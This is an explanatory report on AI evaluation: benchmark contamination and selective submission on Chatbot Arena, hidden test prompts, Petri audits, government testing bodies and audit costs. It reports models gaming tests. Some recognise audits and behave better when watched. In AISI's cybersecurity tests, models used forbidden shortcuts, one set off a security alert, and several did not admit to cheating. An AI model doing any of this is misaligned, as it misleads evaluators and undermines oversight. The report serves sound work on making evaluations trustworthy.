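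Medicine already uses the same combination. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* that MedPerf, an open-source platform for testing medical AI, now runs in Google's enclaves, where developers can test models on patient data without revealing the models or seeing the data. Hospitals have no competing model to sell, and Google is not usually the company under test, so its control of the cloud is less of a problem there.

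Trask and colleagues now see legal agreements and code review as the main obstacle, ahead of the hardware. A government body could help by publishing standard contracts and code that labs and auditors had already approved. In March 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed a research agreement with OpenMined (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). The two will use PySyft to study how to run evaluations when the model, data or benchmark must stay confidential, and the findings will feed into voluntary standards. The announcement names no participating lab.

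## Are published tests and tools easier to game?

An enclave can hide an auditor's questions from a lab, but the lab can still get a misleadingly good score without seeing them. Whether publishing a test makes such a score easier to get depends on which part of the test the auditor publishes and on what makes the score misleading.

The best-known problem is contamination, the presence of test items or close variants in a model's training data. It often happens by accident, because developers train models on much of the public internet. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite an early example, in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. A developer can also deliberately tune a model to do better on a particular test without improving the underlying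 ability as much. In selective submission, a developer tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best result. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may change the model's behaviour even if its developer is honest.

### What each published part gives away

| Published part | What a developer could do with it | What a model could do with it | What outsiders gain |
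|---|---|---|---|
| Harness code | Adapt the model to the default prompts and limits | Recognise standard wording, or exploit a bug | They can find bugs and repeat the test |
| Scoring rules | Train the model to please the scorer, or use the scorer as a filter | Write answers that suit the judge | They can challenge bad marking |
| Scenario templates | Train the model on similar situations | Recognise the plot | They can see which behaviours the test covers |
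| Test items | Train the model on the questions and answers | Recall an answer, or look it up online | They can find wrong answers in the key |
| Transcripts | Recover the questions and study the auditor's methods | Learn from training data what tests look like | They can check the scores |

Publishing test items does the most damage because the auditor can't take them back. A bug in the harness is different, since the auditor can fix it once somebody has found it. On most tests, knowing how the harness works is also little help, because a model can't answer a chemistry question by knowing the time limit. Agent tests are riskier. An agent acts inside the test environment, where a bug may expose the answer. (Security testers face a similar problem, since attackers can use public scanners too.)

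Some scoring rules are safer to publish than others. A rule that compares answers with a secret key reveals little that would help a developer game the test, but a judge model's full instructions show the developer what kind of answer scores well.

### Meta's 27 private entries

Chatbot Arena is a hosted service whose users keep supplying new prompts, so nobody can memorise the whole test in advance. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site scores each model from these votes, much as chess federations rate players from wins and losses.

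Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed about two million of these contests. They found that Meta had 27 private variants on the site in the month before it released Llama 4. A company could see its variants' results privately, and only the models it then released got a public score. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

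Testing many variants tends to raise the highest score even if no variant is better than the others. Each score includes some random error because the number of votes is limited. A single score has about a 2.3% chance of being at least two standard errors too high. With 27 equally good variants, the chance that at least one score is that much too high is 1 − 0.977²⁷, or about 46%. On average, the highest score is about 0.56 standard errors too high with two variants, 2.0 with 27 and 2.25 with 50.

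Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model on the leaderboard. The copies scored 1052 and 1069. Each score had a 95% interval of about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10, so the best of 27 identical entries would score about 20 points too high on average. On the usual chess scale, a 20-point lead means winning only about 53% of contests, but the leaderboard is so crowded that four other models ranked between the two copies.

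Arena, as the site is now called, replied that the copies' intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that can pick its best result benefits from this noise. Arena estimated the benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks as new votes arrive. This is consistent with the calculation above, since a gain of 11 points for the best of 50 implies a standard error of about 5, and scores based on more votes have smaller errors.

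Arena had a stronger objection to the paper's simulation, whose result depends on how much the researchers assumed variants differ in quality. The paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

A company that enters more models also gets more of the site's data. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mixture that was 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions marked by an AI judge, so the result may not hold for human votes. But ArenaHard scores closely track Arena scores, so some of the gain would probably carry over.

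Meta had tuned its public entry. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters. Arena then added the version that people could download.

### The rules after the dispute

The policy was less secret than Singh and colleagues suggested. LMSYS (2024), the research group behind Arena, had already published rules allowing companies to test unreleased models anonymously, receive the results privately and withdraw. But it was only after the dispute that Arena promised to state explicitly that every company could test several variants.

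Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, still allows companies to test models privately before release. If a company then releases a model it tested this way, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A company that wants a public score shortly before release must confirm in writing that the released model will be identical to the one tested. Once a test of a public model has begun, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the score.

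Singh and colleagues proposed that Arena publish every private result and cap the number of variants, perhaps at three at once. Arena adopted neither proposal. New votes correct for luck, but the rules don't specify how many are enough. If Arena pools 1,000 votes that were 20 points too favourable with 3,000 new ones, the score is still about 5 points too high. New votes also can't correct for a company choosing the variant that best suits Arena's voters, because that variant really does perform better on Arena, though it may not elsewhere.

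Hosting lets the host count the entries, although it doesn't prevent selective submission. Arena knows how many variants each company has tested and could publish the number. Nobody outside a company can count how often it runs an open benchmark on its own machines before announcing a score.

### Arguments for openness and secrecy

Supporters of open testing argue that public inspection finds flaws, and that a sound test should still work after its method is published. Cryptographers have a similar rule, that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

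Inspecting a tool can help people find its flaws. Petri, the open-source tool that simulates conversations to test for bad behaviour, has a default judge that rates every kind of behaviour in one pass. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges with human ratings of 65 transcripts and found that the default judge agreed with the humans less often than a judge that rated one kind at a time. Some of the researchers work for organisations that develop Petri, so they might have found this without public code, but outsiders could have found it too because the code is public.

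The argument for secrecy is strongest for tests with a finite set of questions, because such a test soon measures memory once the answers are known. Truong and colleagues add an economic argument. If a company doesn't know how much each part of a test counts towards the total, it can't concentrate on the part that counts most, so it has to spread its effort more widely.

One proposal is to publish a test's design (what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so) but hide its content, including the questions, answers and marking rules. The SAT, the American college entrance exam, works roughly like this, as do NIST's face recognition tests. AI tests need tighter secrecy than the SAT because students forget most of the questions, whereas the developer of a closed model receives every question through its API. This division seems sensible, but hiding the marking rules prevents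 outsiders from challenging a bad mark.

### AILuminate's practice and official prompts

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes MLCommons's safety benchmark of the same name, which has 24,000 English prompts in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm. MLCommons drew 12,000 at random for practice and 12,000 for the official test. It published a tenth of the practice prompts, gives developers the rest on request and keeps the official ones hidden.

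The random draw makes cheating easier to detect. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 2% of prompts. If nobody has trained it on the practice prompts, its practice and official scores should be within about 0.4 percentage points of each other 95% of the time. A model that scores 1% on the practice test and 2% on the official one has probably learned the practice prompts.

The check is weaker against a developer who tunes a model more broadly. MLCommons let its suppliers write some prompts as variants of others, so the official test may contain close variants of a practice prompt. Training on the practice prompt could improve the model's answers to both, and no gap would appear.

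MLCommons also hides its scorer, a group of AI models that vote on whether each answer is unsafe. Otherwise, a developer could use the same scorer to block every answer that would lose marks. The model would then get a perfect score even if some of its answers were still unsafe. But hiding the scorer also prevents outsiders from examining why it makes errors, which were the largest source of uncertainty that Ghosh and colleagues observed.

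Developers can still practise for the MLCommons benchmark, because MLCommons offers one practice test with an open-source scorer and another with the private scorer. Repeated use of the private scorer could teach a developer a good deal about how it marks. In a questionnaire about the benchmark's weaknesses, its makers recorded that they had not adopted a tight limit on the number of runs.

MLCommons's rules forbid some of this. A developer may not train a model to refuse questions simply because they fall into the benchmark's categories, and the model it advertises must be the one MLCommons tested. Breaking the rules can lead to a permanent ban. MLCommons relies partly on developers' own declarations to enforce these rules.

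### Replacing the questions

Hidden questions also become less useful over time, because they may leak or models may become so good that nearly all of them pass. MLCommons' *Continuous Prompt Stewardship* (2026) cites BenchRisk, a framework for judging benchmark quality, on which 26 benchmarks had a median longevity score of 5 out of 100. AILuminate scored 75, but BenchRisk appears to have grown out of the questionnaire that AILuminate's makers completed, so they had an unusual opportunity to prepare for it.

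MLCommons plans to decide which prompts to retire with item response theory, a method from school and medical exams. In a common version, a model with safety level θ handles a prompt safely with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where *b* is the prompt's difficulty and *a* is how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones. Take two models whose safety levels differ by one, and let *a* be 1. On a prompt with a difficulty halfway between them, they succeed 38% and 62% of the time. On a much easier prompt, they might succeed 98.2% and 99.3% of the time, and it would take thousands of such prompts to distinguish them reliably.

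Besides paying writers, anyone who commissions new prompts has to check them and keep them secret. For the first version, MLCommons hired three suppliers, and 15 volunteers checked 30 to 50 prompts each for realism, which is at most 750 checks and a small fraction of the pool. It now wants to recruit volunteers and members of the public as authors. This should make the prompts more varied, but MLCommons would have to train and check many more people, any of whom could leak a prompt.

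Estimating a prompt's difficulty also requires trying it on several models. If those models are closed, their developers receive the prompt before its first official use. MLCommons arranges with developers to let its prompts through their abuse filters, which makes the test easier for the developers to recognise. It could instead try new prompts on open-weight models on its own machines, but these may be less capable than the models it wants to distinguish.

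### Petri's improvised scenarios

Another way to avoid overused questions is to write new ones during the test. Petri comes with published seeds, which are short scenario descriptions. Its auditor model improvises a new conversation from each one, so memorising an earlier transcript is of limited use. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* offers more than 170 seeds, and auditors can write their own and keep them private.

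However, improvised scenarios often look artificial, and a target model that identifies a scenario as a likely test may behave better than it would with real users. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes clues in the environment, such as an implausible reply from a tool, from clues in the task, such as unusual access to secrets. Auditors can remove the clues in the environment, but the clues in the task are often what leads the model to misbehave.

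The 2.0 release reduced these clues in two ways. A classifier checks each message from the auditor model and sends back any that look implausible to be rewritten, and Anthropic's staff rewrote existing seeds to add detail and make the temptations less obvious. For Claude models, the two measures together reduced voiced awareness, in which a model says it may be in a test, by a median of 47.3%. At that rate, a model that voiced awareness in 20% of audits would do so in about 10.5%. The classifier alone reduced voiced awareness by 37.2%, and the new seeds alone reduced it by 21.7%.

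The changes also made some results harder to interpret. Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but Anthropic read the transcripts and found that some of these models had missed the better-hidden opportunities. A low rate of bad behaviour may therefore mean only that the model failed to detect an opportunity to misbehave.

Petri 3.0 introduced Dish, an add-on that runs the target in a real scaffold, such as Claude Code, with the system prompt and tools it normally has. Anthropic described the result as far more realistic. Ahlqvist and colleagues tested this by showing a copy of the target two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asking which looked more real. If the copy couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the audit 50% of the time.

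They also tested critique refinement, in which a copy of the target criticises each of the auditor's draft messages and picks the most realistic version. The table shows how often the target chose the audit as more real.

| Target model | Coding tests, standard Petri | Coding tests, with Dish | General tests, standard Petri | General tests, with critique refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 21% | 10% | 26% |
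| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 2% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 3% | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.1% | 3% | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1% | 3% | 14% | 23% |

Dish's gains were statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and it did not reduce how often models voiced suspicion. Critique refinement did reduce this, but it costs roughly as much as extending an audit from 30 turns to 235. When the researchers spent a similar amount on longer audits, they found more worrying behaviour, but the conversations were less realistic. Critique refinement also lets a copy of the audited model help write its own audit. The researchers saw no sign that the copies colluded, but GPT-5.5's suggestions often steered scenarios away from their original purpose.

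These percentages probably exaggerate the problem, because a model in an audit has no real transcript to compare against. Measuring voiced awareness understates it, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. Better opening prompts may not help much. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* describes a generator whose prompts were hard to distinguish from those of real users, but giving it to Petri's auditor did not make whole audits more realistic. Hiding the seeds wouldn't solve this, since a new scenario can look just as artificial as a published one.

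### Models that cheat without their developer's help

A model may also break the rules during a test. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that each of the five models it had checked in its cybersecurity tests tried to cheat in at least some of its 475 runs, although AISI had not told any of them to. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as using a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach a goal by an unintended shortcut. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

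These are attempts, and AISI's automated monitor may have missed some. More capable models did not consistently cheat more, so AISI thinks the details of a model's training matter as well as its ability. Asking the models whether they had cheated was not a reliable check, because they did not always admit it. They described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

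Models tried to game even the tests run on a government's own systems. One model kept trying so persistently at a task AISI had accidentally made impossible that it set off a security alert. It did no damage, but AISI thinks the attempt could have worked against less secure infrastructure. An auditor therefore needs a well-protected test environment whether or not its code is public, and outside inspection may help find weak points before a model does.

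AISI's staff read transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and as far as they know, cheating has not inflated any published score. Readers have to trust them on this unless AISI shares the transcripts confidentially with another institute.

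## What does a government-run evaluation service add, and what does it risk?

AISI can ask readers to trust its checks partly because taxpayers fund it and it has no model to sell. Other governments have also begun to help with audits or do the testing themselves. Their work consists of writing software that any auditor can use, running tests, and forcing companies to give testers access to their models. The risks differ because a government can withhold a test result but can't take back open-source software once it has been released.

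### The software Britain gave away

The UK government set up AISI in late 2023, and in May 2024 the institute released Inspect, the software it had written for its own evaluations. The licence lets anyone use, change and sell the code. A test in Inspect has a dataset of questions, "solvers" that take the model from the question to its answer (by prompting it, giving it tools or running an agent), and a scorer. Because these parts are separate, an auditor can combine new questions with an existing scorer, or run the same test on another company's model by changing a setting. Inspect can also run an agent's programs in a sandbox, and it keeps a log of each run.

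AISI now maintains Inspect with Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that took over Petri. Petri is built on Inspect, which METR and Epoch AI also use to run evaluations. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) recommends that public institutes help other auditors with shared tools like Inspect.

Releasing open-source evaluation software, as the British government has done with Inspect, is the least risky thing a government can do for auditors. They can fork Inspect if a future government neglects or weakens it, but they still have to get secret test questions, computing power and access to closed models elsewhere.

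### Hidden data and a public leaderboard

NIST, which also runs the US vulnerability database, provides some of those missing parts through AITE, the testing programme it launched in July 2026. Data providers supply an unpublished dataset and a task to perform on it, and model providers submit models (NIST, 2026). A genetics laboratory, for example, could give NIST images that have never been online. The laboratory would learn which models read them best without building a test, and developers could compare their models with others but would not get the images to train on.

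NIST plans to publish a leaderboard with each model's name, task, metric, score and uncertainty. A developer that enters should therefore be unable to keep a bad score private, which Scale AI's customers could do, but it can still decide not to enter. NIST promises in its question-and-answer page, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, to protect the data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for sensitive material that is not secret.

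The programme started with only three image-analysis tasks, on quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in public-safety videos, and results from a single model. NIST planned to begin the evaluation period in August. It will accept very few new tests and models in the first of four phases, a small number in the second, a large number in the third and a growing number in the fourth. NIST eventually hopes to have hundreds of tests, but it has set no dates because progress depends on its capacity and on how many people take part.

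AITE's first three tasks measure how well models interpret images, although Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* described it as a way to test safety. A model could score highest on all three and still help someone write malware. NIST warns that scores on so few tasks may not predict performance on others. For now, AITE is less useful as a safety test than as a demonstration that a public tester can hide its data while publishing its rules and scores.

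### CAISI and the models nobody else can test

CAISI, another part of NIST, does the more sensitive work. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. Its 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives that total but not how many of the evaluations CAISI has published.

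Developers often give CAISI models with their safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, with experts from other agencies. For example, a realistic test of whether a model could help someone attack a power station might use weaknesses that the government has found in real control systems and could never show to a private auditor.

CAISI cannot lose a customer by reporting bad news, because no lab pays it for these tests. But it still needs the labs' permission, because the agreements are voluntary. AISI's pre-release tests and national institutes' joint exercises also depend on agreements. A lab that disliked a public tester's findings could refuse to supply its next model, much as it could with METR.

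The public sees less of this work than it used to. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that administration officials told CAISI in June to pause its public reports while the government implemented a new executive order. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid insecure models.

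In November the Associated Press reported that the center had stopped publishing its research, but the center has published at least one assessment since the reported pause began. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a web page under the center's new name, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that wasn't released until 16 June. One assessment doesn't establish a policy, but it suggests that the center may still publish its findings about foreign models.

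### Europe's power to demand access

Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act lets the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, evaluate general-purpose models without relying on the developer's goodwill. The Office can do this when the developer's documents are not enough to show whether it is obeying the Act, or when the Office is investigating a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models. Such an investigation may follow a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

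The Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. It can also appoint outside experts who are independent of AI developers to do the evaluation. A company that refuses access or gives misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is a stronger deterrent than anything an ordinary auditor could put in a contract, and it might discourage a developer from describing one model to the Office while selling another.

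Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the European market by then.

The Office can demand access, but it also needs people who know how to use it. It can appoint outside experts, but many of those who understand these models best have worked for or been paid by the labs, and a strict independence test may exclude some of them. The Office is also part of the Commission, a political body with its own industrial policy, and most of the leading developers it would examine are American. But a company that thinks the Commission has treated it unfairly can challenge a fine in the EU's courts.

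### When a public auditor is worth the trouble

Stein and colleagues approached the choice between public and private auditors by looking at nine auditing regimes in other high-risk industries. They ranked each by how critical its audits were and how far public bodies took part. Their measure of criticality combines four things:

- how much harm a failure could do to outsiders;
- how uncertain the risks are;
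- how costly it is to check a company's claims;
- how sensitive the information is that auditors need.

Public bodies tended to play a larger role in auditing where audits were more critical and a few companies dominated the market. In aviation, they are heavily involved in designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only supervises them. There are too many devices for a government to test each one, and a faulty device usually does much less damage than a faulty plane.

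Stein and colleagues derive a three-step rule from these cases. The first step is to ask whether the audit is critical, in which case a public body or an auditor it appoints should do it. The second is to ask who has, or could efficiently build, the staff, skills and access. The third is to match the auditor to those needs. For AI, they conclude that public bodies should take a direct part in safety-critical tests, especially those that require looking inside a model or using more than its ordinary interface. Private firms under public supervision could handle black-box tests and check a company's security and management. Governments can probably manage the critical tests because few companies build the most advanced models.

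The rule is sensible, but the evidence for it is limited. The study acknowledges that it describes who audits in each industry, not whether the audits work. Some of its measurements are also crude. For example, it estimated public concern about an industry's risks by counting Google News results.

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues) covers the narrower question of who should write a test. A government institute could do it alone, work with hired experts, pay outsiders to do it independently or leave it to the AI company. The abstract mentions nine criteria for choosing between these options, but the text has only eight numbered criteria, four about the risk and four about the method.

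| Criterion | What to ask | Who it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Does the test need rare expertise, for example in virology? | Whoever has the experts |
| Sensitive information | Does it need classified data? | Government, or contractors with security clearance |
| Urgency | Could the harm come soon, with no good test available? | Whoever can work fastest |
| Incentives | How important is it that the writer wants to prevent the harm? | Government, if companies and outside testers have conflicting interests |
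| Model access | Does the writer need more access than the public has? | The AI company, or outsiders to whom it gives special access |
| Cost | How expensive are the data, experts and computing? | Whoever has enough money |
| Technical skill | Does the method need experience with prompting or a model's internals? | Often the private sector |
| Verifiability | Can a public body check that the test works? | Outsiders or companies, if the answer is yes |

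A decision-maker uses the criteria first to identify who can write the test, then to choose the fastest candidate who is independent enough. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that governments write in-house the test, conducted with access to the model's internals, of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons, because this may need classified information. For tests of how much a model helps a person using only unclassified information, they would fund several outside groups and perhaps require companies to write tests as well. They recommend the same for black-box tests of cyberattacks, because many experts work outside government and most of the necessary information isn't secret.

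### Six months of American policy

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), required a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, would set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. News reports often describe this as 30 days before public release, but public release may come later. The order also states that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence for releasing a model.

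Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to bar foreigners, including foreign employees of American companies, from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In response, Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts. The department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. According to Lawfare, this was the first time the US government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

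On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wider launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the threat of export controls had made the scheme voluntary in name only. The Center usually opposes Trump, but the free-market R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* similarly called the action against Fable the compulsory approval system that the order had ruled out.

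The White House finished the voluntary framework by 3 August, close to the order's 60-day deadline. It did not publish the document, the metrics or a starting date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the records. In September the government handed over 132 pages, but the critic Gary Marcus, who saw them, wrote that they revealed the framework only "very partly" (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). In November the White House's cyber office declined to produce key documents, despite its September agreement with the nonprofit (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

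The four measures of criticality support much of what the government did. Advanced hacking ability could harm millions of people who never use the model, the risks are uncertain, a lab's claims are hard to check, and the best tests may rely on secrets, so involving the NSA is reasonable. Thurnherr and colleagues would also pay outsiders to write black-box cyber tests. The order doesn't provide for that, but the government could still do it separately.

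Events cast more doubt on an assumption both papers share, that government evaluators are open to scrutiny. Stein and colleagues rate public bodies as highly independent because they face public scrutiny. But if a threshold is secret, companies cannot challenge it and journalists cannot check whether every lab faced the same one. The nine industry cases are also all civilian, so they offer little guidance on tests run by an intelligence agency. Thurnherr and colleagues consider whether the government can verify other people's tests, but their criteria don't cover whether anyone can verify the government's.

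### Who decides, and who reports the score

The most serious objection to government testing is political control. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), the Associated Press story from November, cites two unnamed former officials who said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials might soften or alter findings to suit the AI industry. A government could also use its tests to punish a company. Before the export order, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military use of its models. Just Security noted that it was unclear why the order singled out Anthropic. No public evidence shows that the dispute caused the order, but the government hasn't published test results that would let outsiders rule out a connection.

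Defenders reply that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. They also make the good general point that somebody has to be able to stop the release of a truly dangerous model, and that an elected government has a better claim to that power than a private auditor. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict models, subject to public disclosure and court review. Politicians would still make the decision, but they would have to defend it with evidence.

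The decision to release a model doesn't have to affect the measurement. A testing body could report that a model completed 12 of 20 simulated attacks, and ministers could then decide whether that was too many. If the same office sets the threshold, runs the test and approves the release, it can much more easily adjust the score to fit the decision.

### What has to be secret

The case for keeping test questions secret is stronger for cyber tests than for most others, because a test built from real weaknesses could help attackers find those weaknesses. The order allows the government to share its assessments with developers and researchers where appropriate, so outsiders may still benefit from the work.

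But this only justifies keeping the test questions secret, and the rules can still be public. The government could publish which agencies can see a model, how long a decision can take, how a company can appeal and how many models have been tested, all without revealing any attacks. AITE publishes its participation rules but keeps its data secret, and the EU has set out its powers in a statute. The White House may have a good reason to withhold some passages of the framework, but outsiders can't judge that reason while it withholds the key documents.

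Members of both parties want more openness. In his letter, Budd supports the NSA's role and asks only that CAISI be allowed to publish where possible. In October, Democratic senator Maria Cantwell and Republican senator Mike Rounds urged the administration to require federal safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

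### Finding and keeping the testers

Public bodies often have trouble hiring quickly. CAISI's director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, and the replacement resigned a few months later. By November the head of NIST was also running the center. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. If each employee cost $250,000 in pay and overheads, that budget would cover 40 people, with nothing left for computing. Stein and colleagues think a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of people.

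Britain's larger budget suggests that the American shortage is partly a political choice. Governments can also make up for part of the shortage by bringing in outside experts, who can write a test alongside officials with the necessary clearances. ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* describes how CAISI recruits guest researchers and works with nonprofits. Its research with OpenMined is one such partnership. But contractors may also work for the labs, so a government that relies on them has to check for the same conflicts of interest it hoped to avoid by doing the testing itself.

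Thurnherr and colleagues worry that a public institute could become a single point of failure if it lost its funding, and they recommend paying for a range of independent testers while money is available. The instruction to stop publishing shows that an institute can fail this way even when it keeps its funding.

### A government's own stake in the models

Neither paper gives much weight to a government's own interest in the result. The NSA spies on foreign networks and protects American ones, so a model that is very good at finding software flaws is both useful and dangerous to it. The US government also buys AI systems and wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones. The center's official tasks include assessing rivals' systems and ensuring US "dominance" of international standards.

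A defender could answer that this gives the government a strong reason to get the facts right. It has to protect its own networks, and overly favourable test results would leave them exposed. The order also creates a clearinghouse to find and repair software flaws. This is a good argument for trusting the results officials use in private. It is less convincing for the results they publish, because a government that wants accurate results for its own use may still want its companies to score well in public.

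Readers can check the assessment of GLM-5.2 by downloading the model and testing it themselves, but they can't do this for an unreleased American model that CAISI tested under a confidential agreement.

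## Who can afford to run audits and keep the tools working?

Anyone who wants to check the assessment of GLM-5.2 can download the model and Inspect for free. They then have to rent chips or buy API calls, pay experts to write questions and read transcripts, and repair the test machines. Open-source software saves an auditor the licence fee, but these other costs are usually much larger.

### The price of one agent test

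A fixed set of short questions is fairly cheap to run. Agent tests cost more because the model may call tools hundreds of times before it completes the task or stops trying. The table gives published figures, most of them from *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), which converts chip time into dollars at typical rental prices.

| Test | What the money buys | Approximate cost |
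|---|---|---|
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | One agent, all tasks, once | $8 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | One agent, 75 competitions, once | $5,500 |
| PaperBench (replicating AI research papers) | One agent, 20 papers, once | $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) | Nine models on nine benchmarks, once each | $40,000 |
| AutoformBench (advanced mathematics in the proof language Lean) | Nine models, 341 tasks, once each | $125,606 |

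Most of the cost of running PaperBench comes from model calls. Running an agent on OpenAI's o1, an older model, cost about $400 per paper in API use, or $8,000 for all 20 papers. Grading the work with a small judge model cost another $1,320, and renting chips added a few hundred dollars. Using o1 as the judge would have raised the grading cost to about $16,600, roughly twice the cost of the agent's work.

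Failed runs are expensive too, because an agent that can't solve a task often keeps trying. In *AutoformBench* (2026), the 1,369 unsuccessful runs accounted for 61.8% of the spending. They cost about $57 each on average, compared with $28 for a successful run.

These prices mostly cover one attempt at each task, and a single attempt can make an agent look more reliable than it is. On one customer-service benchmark, an agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when it had to succeed on all eight attempts at a task. Running the whole HAL comparison eight times would cost about $320,000.

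Running a long task even once can be expensive. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR, a model must rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. One run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Another, in which Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a genetics program almost perfectly, took 14 hours and cost $251. For its leaderboard, Epoch AI runs 30 tasks three times each, with a limit of seven days and 10 billion tokens per attempt. If each of the 90 attempts cost $251, testing one model would cost about $22,600. The scaffold and 22 of the 25 programs are open source, so anyone may repeat the test, but few university groups could afford to do so for every new model.

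### What a small budget misses

An auditor can save money by stopping agents early, but this may make a model look safer than it is. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated that, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80% success rate on cybersecurity tasks that would take a human expert roughly 2 hours. When the institute raised the limit to 50 million, the models reached the same success rate on tasks that would take an expert 14 hours. An auditor who could afford only the lower limit would have greatly underestimated the models.

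The right token limit changes as models improve. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* found that doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes in the 2025 joint test of agents. Newer models make better use of extra tokens. The benefit also depends on the subject. On one set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token limit. Auditors therefore have to spend some money to find out how many tokens are enough.

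Auditors can save some money by running fewer tasks. Researchers have cut the computing needed for some fixed question sets by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping models in nearly the same order. For agent tests, choosing only tasks of medium difficulty gives a smaller saving, a factor of about 2 to 3.5. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) describes a cheaper method that eliminates agents in stages. It reached its target for 6.6% of the full cost, but that figure assumes researchers know each task's cost in advance. The same study found that costs on a public leaderboard differed from estimates based on token counts by a factor of up to 11.7, so published costs are only a rough guide.

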